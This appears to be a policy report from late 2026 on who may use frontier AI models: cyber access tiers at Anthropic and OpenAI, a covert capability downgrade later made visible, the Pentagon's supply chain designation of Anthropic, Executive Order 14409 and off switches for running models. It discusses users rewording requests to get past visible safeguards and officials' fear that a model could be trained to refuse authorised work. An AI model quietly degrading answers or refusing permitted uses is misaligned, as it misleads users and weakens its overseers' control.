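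One exercise in the system card helps explain the caution. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams are too few to prove much, and the task was defensive. But if the model can make up for missing expertise, a shortage of specialists will be less of an obstacle to people who want to cause harm.

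### The downgrade that users could not see

The hidden safeguard that Konwinski criticised covered requests for help developing frontier AI, such as building systems that train large models. Requests that looked like attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers went openly to Opus 4.8 from the start.

According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) reproduced on 10 June, Anthropic could weaken Fable's answers by altering the prompt, using "steering vectors" to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model.

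*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. This didn't reassure researchers, who couldn't tell whether they were affected. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that someone using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease could get worse help with the AI part of the work.

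Anthropic hid the safeguard because people can probe one they can see, rewording a request until it passes. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be aimed more narrowly and would stop fewer innocent requests. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it called its earlier choice "the wrong tradeoff", in a statement that Willison quoted. It also warned that users might see more false alarms.

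Anthropic was right to give way, because a researcher who gets a refusal can use another model or complain, but one who gets a quietly worse answer may blame the experiment. The restriction on frontier AI development stayed in place, although Willison would have preferred to see it removed. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more generally that knowing how a company trained a model isn't enough to tell users how it will behave, because the company can change that behaviour when it serves the answer. Forethought wants companies to give guarantees about this stage too.

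### Anthropic's three tiers

Since October, Anthropic has been moving Glasswing's members into the Cyber Verification Program, which the hospital engineer applied to. Specialized Access, a tier above the Defense and Red Team tiers she considered, is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government and allows at most 25 users per organisation, compared with 75 for Red Team Access.

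Glasswing members get Specialized Access to the current models without a new review, according to Anthropic. Some of them spent the spring lobbying for a place in Glasswing, and they are now treated as if they had met the published conditions.

Every tier of the programme, even the lowest, now includes Mythos models. In April, only about 50 organisations could use one. By December, an independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription could apply and expect a decision in about two days. An approved researcher would get the model with Defense Access limits, so it still wouldn't develop exploits on request.

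The evidence Anthropic requires for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs only one credential, such as recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work. A government team must name its leader and show its skill. Unlike a company's in-house team, it doesn't have to prove that its organisation has a security programme, and Anthropic doesn't explain this exception.

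Monitoring continues after approval. Anthropic normally keeps customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days, and people review conversations that automated systems flag. The company says it logs every time staff look at this data and doesn't train models on it. Some organisations are exempt, and Anthropic stores none of their data. The rules against extortion, election interference and destroying data apply to every tier. If an organisation exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it removes the extra users.

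### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI's programme centres on verifying who the user is. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). That month it also launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which included an automated identity check. In April it added tiers for people willing to prove that they worked in cyber defence, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported.

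According to SecurityBrief, the programme was to grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. Unlike Mythos 5, it was a version of a model, GPT-5.4, that OpenAI had trained further for defensive work.

OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models, including GPT-6 Sol. Daybreak Red also reduces refusals on the newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds access to GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to OpenAI, an organisation that wants GPT-6 Cyber needs Red and then separate approval for that model. Even approved users start with the ordinary safeguards and have to switch Daybreak on.

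| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations | Also evidence of skill and past work | Exploit development, authorised attacks |
| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure |
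| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Identity or organisation, intended use | Fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Organisation, security work, intended use | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models |

OpenAI says that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee approval. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A reviewer could use this last criterion to justify almost any decision. An unknown security company would have far more trouble proving that it qualifies than a famous one would.

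After approval, OpenAI's systems can still block a request, slow it down or send it to another model if it looks offensive or ambiguous.

### Organisations and individuals

When an AI company admits an organisation, it leaves part of the vetting to that organisation. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic requires the organisation to attest that it runs background checks on its staff and controls their devices. The organisation then chooses who gets access. Anthropic can hold the organisation responsible if something goes wrong, but has to trust it to know its own employees. On Anthropic's Team plan, meant for smaller groups, approval gives every user in the organisation Defense Access, whether or not they do security work.

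An individual has no employer to vouch for them, so the company relies on documents and account security. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, pay for a plan and sign in with a physical security key. The key makes account theft less likely, but it doesn't help the company judge what the account's owner intends.

Both companies respond to this uncertainty by keeping individuals in the lowest tier. OpenAI says some may have Daybreak Red "as an exception", but nobody can apply for one. This hurts independent researchers, who often look for flaws in other people's software and may need an exploit to show that a flaw matters. Someone with the same skills at a large testing firm has a much better chance of getting the tools.

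### Losing access and asking why

Anthropic has published general reasons for turning organisations away. In October, these included work that isn't mainly defensive, trouble confirming who the applicant is, and a legal environment where the organisation could be forced to share its access. The company was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can use these reasons to guess what went wrong, but Anthropic doesn't promise to tell them which one applied.

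The programme's rules on appeals are unclear. To review an appeal, Anthropic can open the identity records that Persona holds, so some kind of appeal must exist. But the instructions for refused applicants mention only applying again.

OpenAI says its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. The service isn't available in every region. Individuals lose their approval if they turn off the required account security. To regain it, they must turn the security back on, verify their identity again and go through another review.

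OpenAI has also withdrawn Daybreak Blue from some individuals because of a technical problem in its own verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, but did not guarantee approval. Some of them may have been wrongly approved in the first place, but people who had done nothing wrong had to apply again to regain access, possibly under stricter rules. An approved user whose harmless request is blocked is better off, because support will look into it.

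### Rivals and regions

AI companies also cut customers off for reasons unrelated to how they use a model. In June 2025 Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool, said Anthropic had ended nearly all its direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase later fell through.

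In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from regions where it doesn't sell, such as China. Until then, those firms' subsidiaries elsewhere could sign up. Anthropic argued that such owners could face legal pressure to share data or help intelligence services.

Neither cut-off depended on any misuse by the customer, although few people would expect a business to supply its main rival, and the fear of government pressure is reasonable. The ownership rule has a clear threshold, so a company can work out whether it is excluded. The security programme's test of an applicant's legal environment is more flexible. It could admit a trustworthy company that a fixed rule would exclude, but it also makes it easier for the reviewer to reject one for undisclosed reasons.

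### What defenders gained, and who gained with them

By 2 June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, or about 200 per partner in two months. This is strong evidence that early access helped them search for vulnerabilities.

It is not a count of repairs, though, and Anthropic says that the slow part is now confirming flaws, reporting them and fixing them.

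Both companies have put money into this. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits for using its models, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and in August announced another $35 million in credits. Credits are more useful to a project that lacks computing power than to a volunteer who lacks time.

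Early access offered firms a competitive advantage as well as safer software. Of the 17 companies that OpenAI named in April, eight were banks or investment firms. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were on that list and were also Glasswing launch partners. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so their competitors had reason to worry. Axios argued that access to models had become a source of advantage in the industry, alongside talent and data.

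Some firms already advertise their verified access to restricted models. IT Brief quoted the product chief of ArmorCode, a security company, as saying that verified access through Anthropic's programme let ArmorCode's teams reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary would, which gave customers a more accurate picture of their risks.

Anthropic also influences which products its customers can sell. A firm that wants to use its access on behalf of clients needs separate approval for each service, and Anthropic isn't yet accepting products that let clients prompt the model. OpenAI sends firms that want to serve outside customers to a separate partner programme.

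Anthropic competes with some of these firms, and it decided when its competitors could enter a market where it was already selling. Its product, Claude Security, began using Mythos 5 in August, when chosen partners were still building the model into their own tools. In early October other firms could only express interest in offering a comparable product, and by December they could apply. Anthropic did follow the safety rule itself, since Claude Security also keeps users from prompting Mythos directly.

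Giving a few partner firms early access in April was probably justified, because so many people run their software and the alternative was to wait. The case for favouring those firms weakens as similar models spread. By opening Defense Access to individuals, Anthropic has removed much of the unfairness for ordinary defensive work, but not for work that only its higher tiers permit.

### Who should assign the tiers

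Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take vetting decisions away from AI companies. They divide AI into three tiers. *AI for Learning* is deliberately limited in capability, and anyone may use it anonymously or download it. *AI for Exploration* serves researchers and businesses, with stricter identity checks for more capable systems. *Full-Scale Frontier AI* is for vetted organisations, which can't download the model, and their use is recorded.

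A system's tier depends on its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The system gets the highest tier that any of these factors indicates, so a developer couldn't put a powerful system in the lowest tier by calling it educational.

Toh and Jain consider three possible judges. Developers are fast, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have authority but move slowly. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that would certify each tier using published tests, with national AI safety institutes handling certification in their own countries.

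The criteria classify AI systems, a task that differential access leaves to the developer. They can place Mythos in the top tier, but they don't determine whether a particular hospital or researcher should be allowed to use it, which is the decision applicants most want to contest.

The tiers also fit today's products badly. Fable 5.2 is a frontier model that anyone can buy, with classifiers that restrict its use on dangerous subjects. If the independent body judged it by the underlying model's capability, only vetted organisations could use it, and the public would lose a tool that is mostly harmless in its restricted form. The body would have to assess the model and its safeguards together, and do so again whenever the company changed a classifier.

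It would also need the power to make companies accept its decisions. The US government is currently the only outside party that Anthropic names in its reviews for Specialized Access.

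## How governments decide who may use new models

At the start of 2026, American AI companies chose their own customers, including the US government. By July, federal officials were asking companies to hold new models back from the public and helping choose who got them first. Congress had passed no law giving them that role. Officials relied on powers meant for procurement and export control, and on requests that companies found hard to refuse.

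### Two limits on military use

The change began with a dispute over what the government could do with a model. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than the public. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

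The two limits existed only in writing. Anthropic couldn't see what military users asked Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the Department of Defense (now calling itself the Department of War) had already installed. The department seemed comfortable with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

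That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law doesn't address. If he was right, "lawful" was a weak criterion, since much AI surveillance would be legal simply because no law yet prohibited it.

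Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are somewhat inconsistent, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

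Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

### The case for each side

The label comes from laws against sabotage. The statute Hegseth cited in his letter to Anthropic covers the risk that an adversary will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. In 2012, when the department wrote instructions for an earlier version of this law, it had in mind foreign spies, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

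Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic now belonged in this group. He described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile party, and warned that Anthropic could disable it or change its behaviour during a war. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

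The memo makes a good argument in heated language. Nobody can inspect a model and list everything it will refuse to do, and the supplier trains every new version. A supplier that publicly opposes a policy has a motive to train the next version to resist it. Testers might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, and a commander could discover it at a critical moment. Democratic accountability is another concern, since voters can remove a president who misuses the army but not the head of Anthropic.

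Joel Thayer (2026) made a more careful version of the case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepted that courts may review national security decisions and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

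Anthropic mostly disputed the facts. The memo didn't explain how the company could access a model once it was installed, and the government later backed away from the suggestion that it could. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new model before using it.

The department also did not act as if it were dealing with a saboteur. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, began to deploy Mythos, according to news reports that the district court cited.

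The Pentagon's argument is a good reason for it not to buy Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. But the argument is a weak justification for what Hegseth had announced, which was roughly that a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude to do its accounts.

### Two courts disagree

The department had invoked two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found the designation arbitrary and outside the terms of the statute. She entered final judgment for Anthropic and vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She did not question the department's freedom to choose a different supplier.

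A week later Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement did not necessarily defy the ruling, because the department had made a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That designation was before a different court, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

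In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing military AI purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then Anthropic had support from 149 former judges, retired military officers, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in their personal capacities.

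At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticised Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

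The courts disagreed about how much suspicion justifies the supply label. Lin looked for a concrete reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. The majority in Washington required only a reasonable fear. By that standard, almost any AI company that limits how the government may use its models could be labeled, because any of them could train its next model differently. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the majority stressed the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Much of that support, however, came from Michael's memo.

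On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The trade association CCIA, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that other contractors are now less certain what could get them excluded.

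The request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on. The Pentagon can keep Claude out until the court acts.

### Executive Order 14409

Soon the government was also involved in deciding who else could use new models. On 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

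The order creates a category called the "covered frontier model" for models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold that officials set through a classified testing process. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting several other officials.

Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners.

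The 30 days come before the partners get the model, though news coverage often describes them as a review before public release. The government gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

There are sensible reasons to keep the threshold secret. Attackers could learn from a published test which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents developers from planning around the threshold and outsiders from checking whether officials apply it equally to every company. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much to disclose.

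The threshold also covers only hacking ability. A model that was outstanding at designing biological viruses or political campaigns would fall outside the order if it were mediocre at breaking into computers. Someone worried about exclusive access would want officials to assess those other abilities too.

The NSA makes sense as gatekeeper because few civilian agencies could judge an advanced hacking tool. The drawback is that the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that nobody else has yet. A month's lead is modest at the pace of progress in 2026, but a month is plenty of time to look for vulnerabilities that other people haven't found.

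The most reassuring part for companies is section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Section 5(c) is less reassuring. It provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a hospital that the government left off a partner list could not use the order to get on it.

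The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to practical gaps. A developer could decline to take part, or officials could find 30 days too short to identify the risks. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for 2027 to run the clearinghouse the order creates. Companies that take part can expect closer cooperation with security agencies, but also more probing questions about how they build their models.

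Three days after the order, Trump signed a separate memorandum on national security. In it, he told officials to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The order had already put national security agencies ahead of other users in the queue for new models.

Government testing of unreleased models wasn't new, as Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology examine major models before and after release. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray nevertheless saw a change in the Trump administration's approach, since the administration had not previously been directly involved in evaluating frontier models before release. The government also went further than testing by helping to choose the first customers.

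### A limited release for GPT-5.6

OpenAI soon had to decide how voluntary the arrangement was. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Two weeks later OpenAI was ready to launch its GPT-5.6 series, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had planned to open the models to everyone, but on 26 June it started with a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was "at the request of the US government". OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given a broad launch the "green light". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* collects these statements and argues that they show a practice of government approval.

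It isn't clear who chose the partners. OpenAI's wording suggests that it drew up the list and told the government. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, describes the recipients as vetted by the federal government. OpenAI was still the gatekeeper if officials only received the names, but it shared that role if they could reject any. In that case, a rejected customer would have had no way of knowing which of the two had refused.

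The restriction lasted about twelve days, whereas Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners for months. A delay of twelve days might be reasonable for a last check on a strong hacking model, but no outsider could say what officials had checked for or what made them stop worrying.

In *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting a model approved. It expected other companies to have the same problem with any model as capable as Mythos. Axios made a similar criticism earlier that month in *Trump's shadow AI policy*, which described interventions in one company after another without clear rules.

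### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had ordered in June. According to the order, it coordinates the search for flaws, checks that they are real and helps decide which to repair first. This coordination is useful because companies that scan the same program with similar models may otherwise send its maintainers duplicate reports.

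The part of the order that sets up the clearinghouse doesn't give it any role in deciding who may use a model. But the same week, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use frontier models. The partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval. One source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving them, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

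A White House official said companies take part voluntarily and denied that the government provides "approvals for AI releases", The Next Web reports.

The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because the official's denial was about releases, while CNBC's sources were talking about customers. The government could leave a company free to launch a model and still insist on approving the first organisations to get it. The June order mentions selecting partners together with developers, so some government role in the selection is public policy. It is unclear whether a company can overrule officials who object to an organisation.

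The denial about releases is hard to reconcile with the "green light" that Axios had reported about a week earlier. The evidence against the denial about customers comes from two anonymous people, only one of whom described Gold Eagle's role. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications with the government, so officials have a role in some customer decisions, but that doesn't mean they approve every customer.

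The June order contains no application form, list of qualifications or deadline for an answer for organisations that want to become trusted partners. It directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but doesn't connect that task to the choice of early partners. The hospital engineer could apply to Anthropic, ask CISA for help or approach Gold Eagle, and still not know whose approval she needed.

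The government has a case for being involved. Officials may know from intelligence which power company is under attack, and a developer usually won't. Developers left to themselves also tend to favour large customers, as in the first Glasswing list. And a government should be able to notice if two developers are helping the same bank while nobody helps the water system.

Others worried that delays would help Chinese competitors. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day of CNBC's report, and it matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." Stratfor thought that limits on American models could help Chinese rivals sell theirs abroad. This argument is strongest for long restrictions on ordinary use, and OpenAI is unlikely to have lost many customers over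 twelve days of limited access.

### A framework that few people have read

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They finished around that date, an official told CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House then declined to say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

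This secrecy is harder to justify than the secrecy of the threshold. A technical test of hacking ability may deserve to be classified, but the steps for submitting a model, the rules for protecting a developer's trade secrets and the method for choosing partners probably don't. The administration could have published these and kept only the test secret.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September the large AI developers had seen the framework and most open-source developers had not. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. A large company that knows the procedure can schedule its launch around it, while a smaller one that hasn't seen it may discover in the final week that it has to wait.

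The difference matters most for open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights can't start with twenty partners and add more later, so it needs to know before release whether officials will object.

On 13 October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things that outsiders didn't know, such as which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may also show its model to a foreign government. The last of these could put a developer in a difficult position, because other governments also want to test models before their citizens use them. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress's analysis, so the two pieces are one critic's view, but members of Congress had made similar complaints. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that several senators wrote to the administration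 for details and that lawmakers attacked its approach as "ad-hoc".

### How a request binds without a statute

A company can legally refuse a voluntary request, but its decision depends on what it expects to happen if it does. By late June, AI companies had two recent examples of what the government could do. Anthropic lost its government business within a day of refusing the Pentagon's contract terms, and the Commerce Department later showed that it could end public access to a model by sending a letter.

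The two actions showed that officials had strong powers and were willing to use them. Neither was a punishment for declining to join the June framework, so they don't prove that a refusal would have had the same result. The Center for American Progress calls the export controls an "implicit threat" to all future frontier models. Officials wouldn't need to mention that threat to OpenAI, which could learn about the controls from the news.

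Keeping the threshold secret makes the request more binding. A company that knew the threshold could check that its model was safely below it and launch without asking. A cautious company that doesn't know will ask first, and will then find the answer awkward to ignore.

Slow courts also help the government, because a company almost always loses less by waiting for approval than by suing, even if it is sure it would win. Lin's judgment for Anthropic came six months after Hegseth's announcement, while OpenAI received approval in twelve days. If OpenAI had sued on 26 June and its case had taken as long, the model would have been on general sale for months before a judge ruled.

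A company that "agrees" to a limited preview might have nothing to sue over. Anthropic could challenge a signed determination and read the memo behind it, but this company has no such document, and the order itself gives it no rights to enforce. Its customers are even worse off, because they see only the company's decision.

Companies also stand to gain from cooperating. Early access helps officials decide which models to buy, and if a company refuses, a competitor may take its place, as OpenAI did at the Pentagon. RUSI thinks a close relationship with the US government could protect a developer from rivals and help it win contracts. A large company might therefore welcome a system that it would oppose as a law.

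The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that an administration can extract concessions when official permission is all that stands between a company and its revenue. The first might concern safety, and a later one the model's output on politics. There is no public evidence that officials have asked for anything of that kind as a condition of release, but there might not be any if the request were private and the company complied.

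"De facto licensing", a phrase that critics on both the left and the right use, is therefore a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, though it less clearly describes every release since. A licensing system normally has rules, an application and a decision. Companies faced a looser process in the summer of 2026, which was in some ways worse for them because they couldn't point to a rule and show that they had met it.

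The Center for American Progress, one of the critics, accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects to one person holding that power in secret.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

In an analysis written in June, soon after the export order, RUSI expected that treating access as a matter of national security would lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

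Each company and each government sets its own access tiers. Some security researchers were already unsure what kind of access a company had given them or how much of a model's behaviour they could test. Outside evaluators had no agreed definition of "sufficient" access for a safety test. RUSI contrasts the US order with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators published powers to demand access.

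RUSI mostly uses "exclusion" to mean the exclusion of other countries. The June directive applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic. RUSI expected such episodes to push other governments to build their own models. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Poorer countries may rely on Chinese open-weight models instead. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models.

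This prediction has a good deal of support. A foreign hospital that depends on an American model now knows that the US government can interrupt its service overnight. But building a national model is expensive, so many of the countries that resent the arrangement will probably keep buying American models.

RUSI considers capture the most serious consequence. Without shared standards, each developer negotiates with the government alone, and officials can shape what it sells. A company that already carries a supply chain label has little leverage to refuse. A common industry standard wouldn't remove the pressure, but RUSI thinks it would help, since a developer could then point to what all its competitors do.

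The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example that, as long as the rules are secret, an administration could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. A hacking model would be an odd tool for a campaign, but Mythos is also a strong general model, and political strategy is one of the skills that Davidson and colleagues most want everyone to have.

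### What is in force in December 2026

The administration's public language changed more in the autumn than its formal powers did. On 29 September Trump signed another order, which replaces the government's term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026; Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). The White House announced an accord with AI companies the same day. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with companies rather than regulate them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

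In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. In principle, this could reduce some of the summer's confusion by giving companies one place to ask questions. The NSA's director still decides which models are covered by the June order.

On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's central goals, and companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor's report, describes the accord as nonbinding. Outside auditors could make the system fairer if they publish their findings, but if they report only to the companies and the government, their work won't help customers find out why a model is unavailable.

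| Measure | What it does | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon designation under the 2018 act | Keeps Claude out of defence systems and defence work | Stands after the ruling of 25 September; rehearing request pending in mid-November |
| Pentagon designation under the older statute | Excluded Anthropic from national security procurement | Lin vacated it on 27 August |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days of early government access, and a joint choice of partners | In force and formally voluntary |
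| August framework | Sets the terms of that access | Still unpublished on 13 October |
| Industry accord | Sets safety goals, including outside audits | Nonbinding, with deadlines since 3 December |

The government's requests have also gone beyond model releases. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

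On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

So a company can decline at least part of what the government asks, particularly when a partner joins it. The NSA has a reasonable case for caution, since systems that rely on a broken code can take years to replace. But the agency both protects and breaks codes, and a weakness that few people know about is valuable to it. Under the companies' restrictions, only a limited group of their own staff and the officials they told know the details, while the people who would have to replace any vulnerable systems wait to hear what is wrong with them.

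## Switching off models already in use

Switching off a model that people already use interrupts their work, so whoever can order it has some power over them. A delayed launch loses the company sales, but hardly anyone depends on a model that isn't out yet.

An *off switch* is any means of stopping a model, account, computing job or chip that is already running. The term is broader than "kill switch", which news reports tend to use and which suggests a single red button. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* points out that no such button exists, because powerful AI systems run across many computers.

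| What stops | Who can order it | How fast it acts | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request | The developer's classifiers, automatically | During the exchange | One user, who may get an older model's answer |
| An account | The provider or the customer's own administrator | No set time | One person or organisation |
| An agent | The customer's administrators | At once, after they review the case | The people relying on that agent |
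| A research job | The developer's staff or monitoring software | Within 35 seconds of the order at OpenAI | The developer's researchers |
| A model, for everyone | The developer, sometimes because a government leaves it little choice | The same evening in June 2026 | Every customer |

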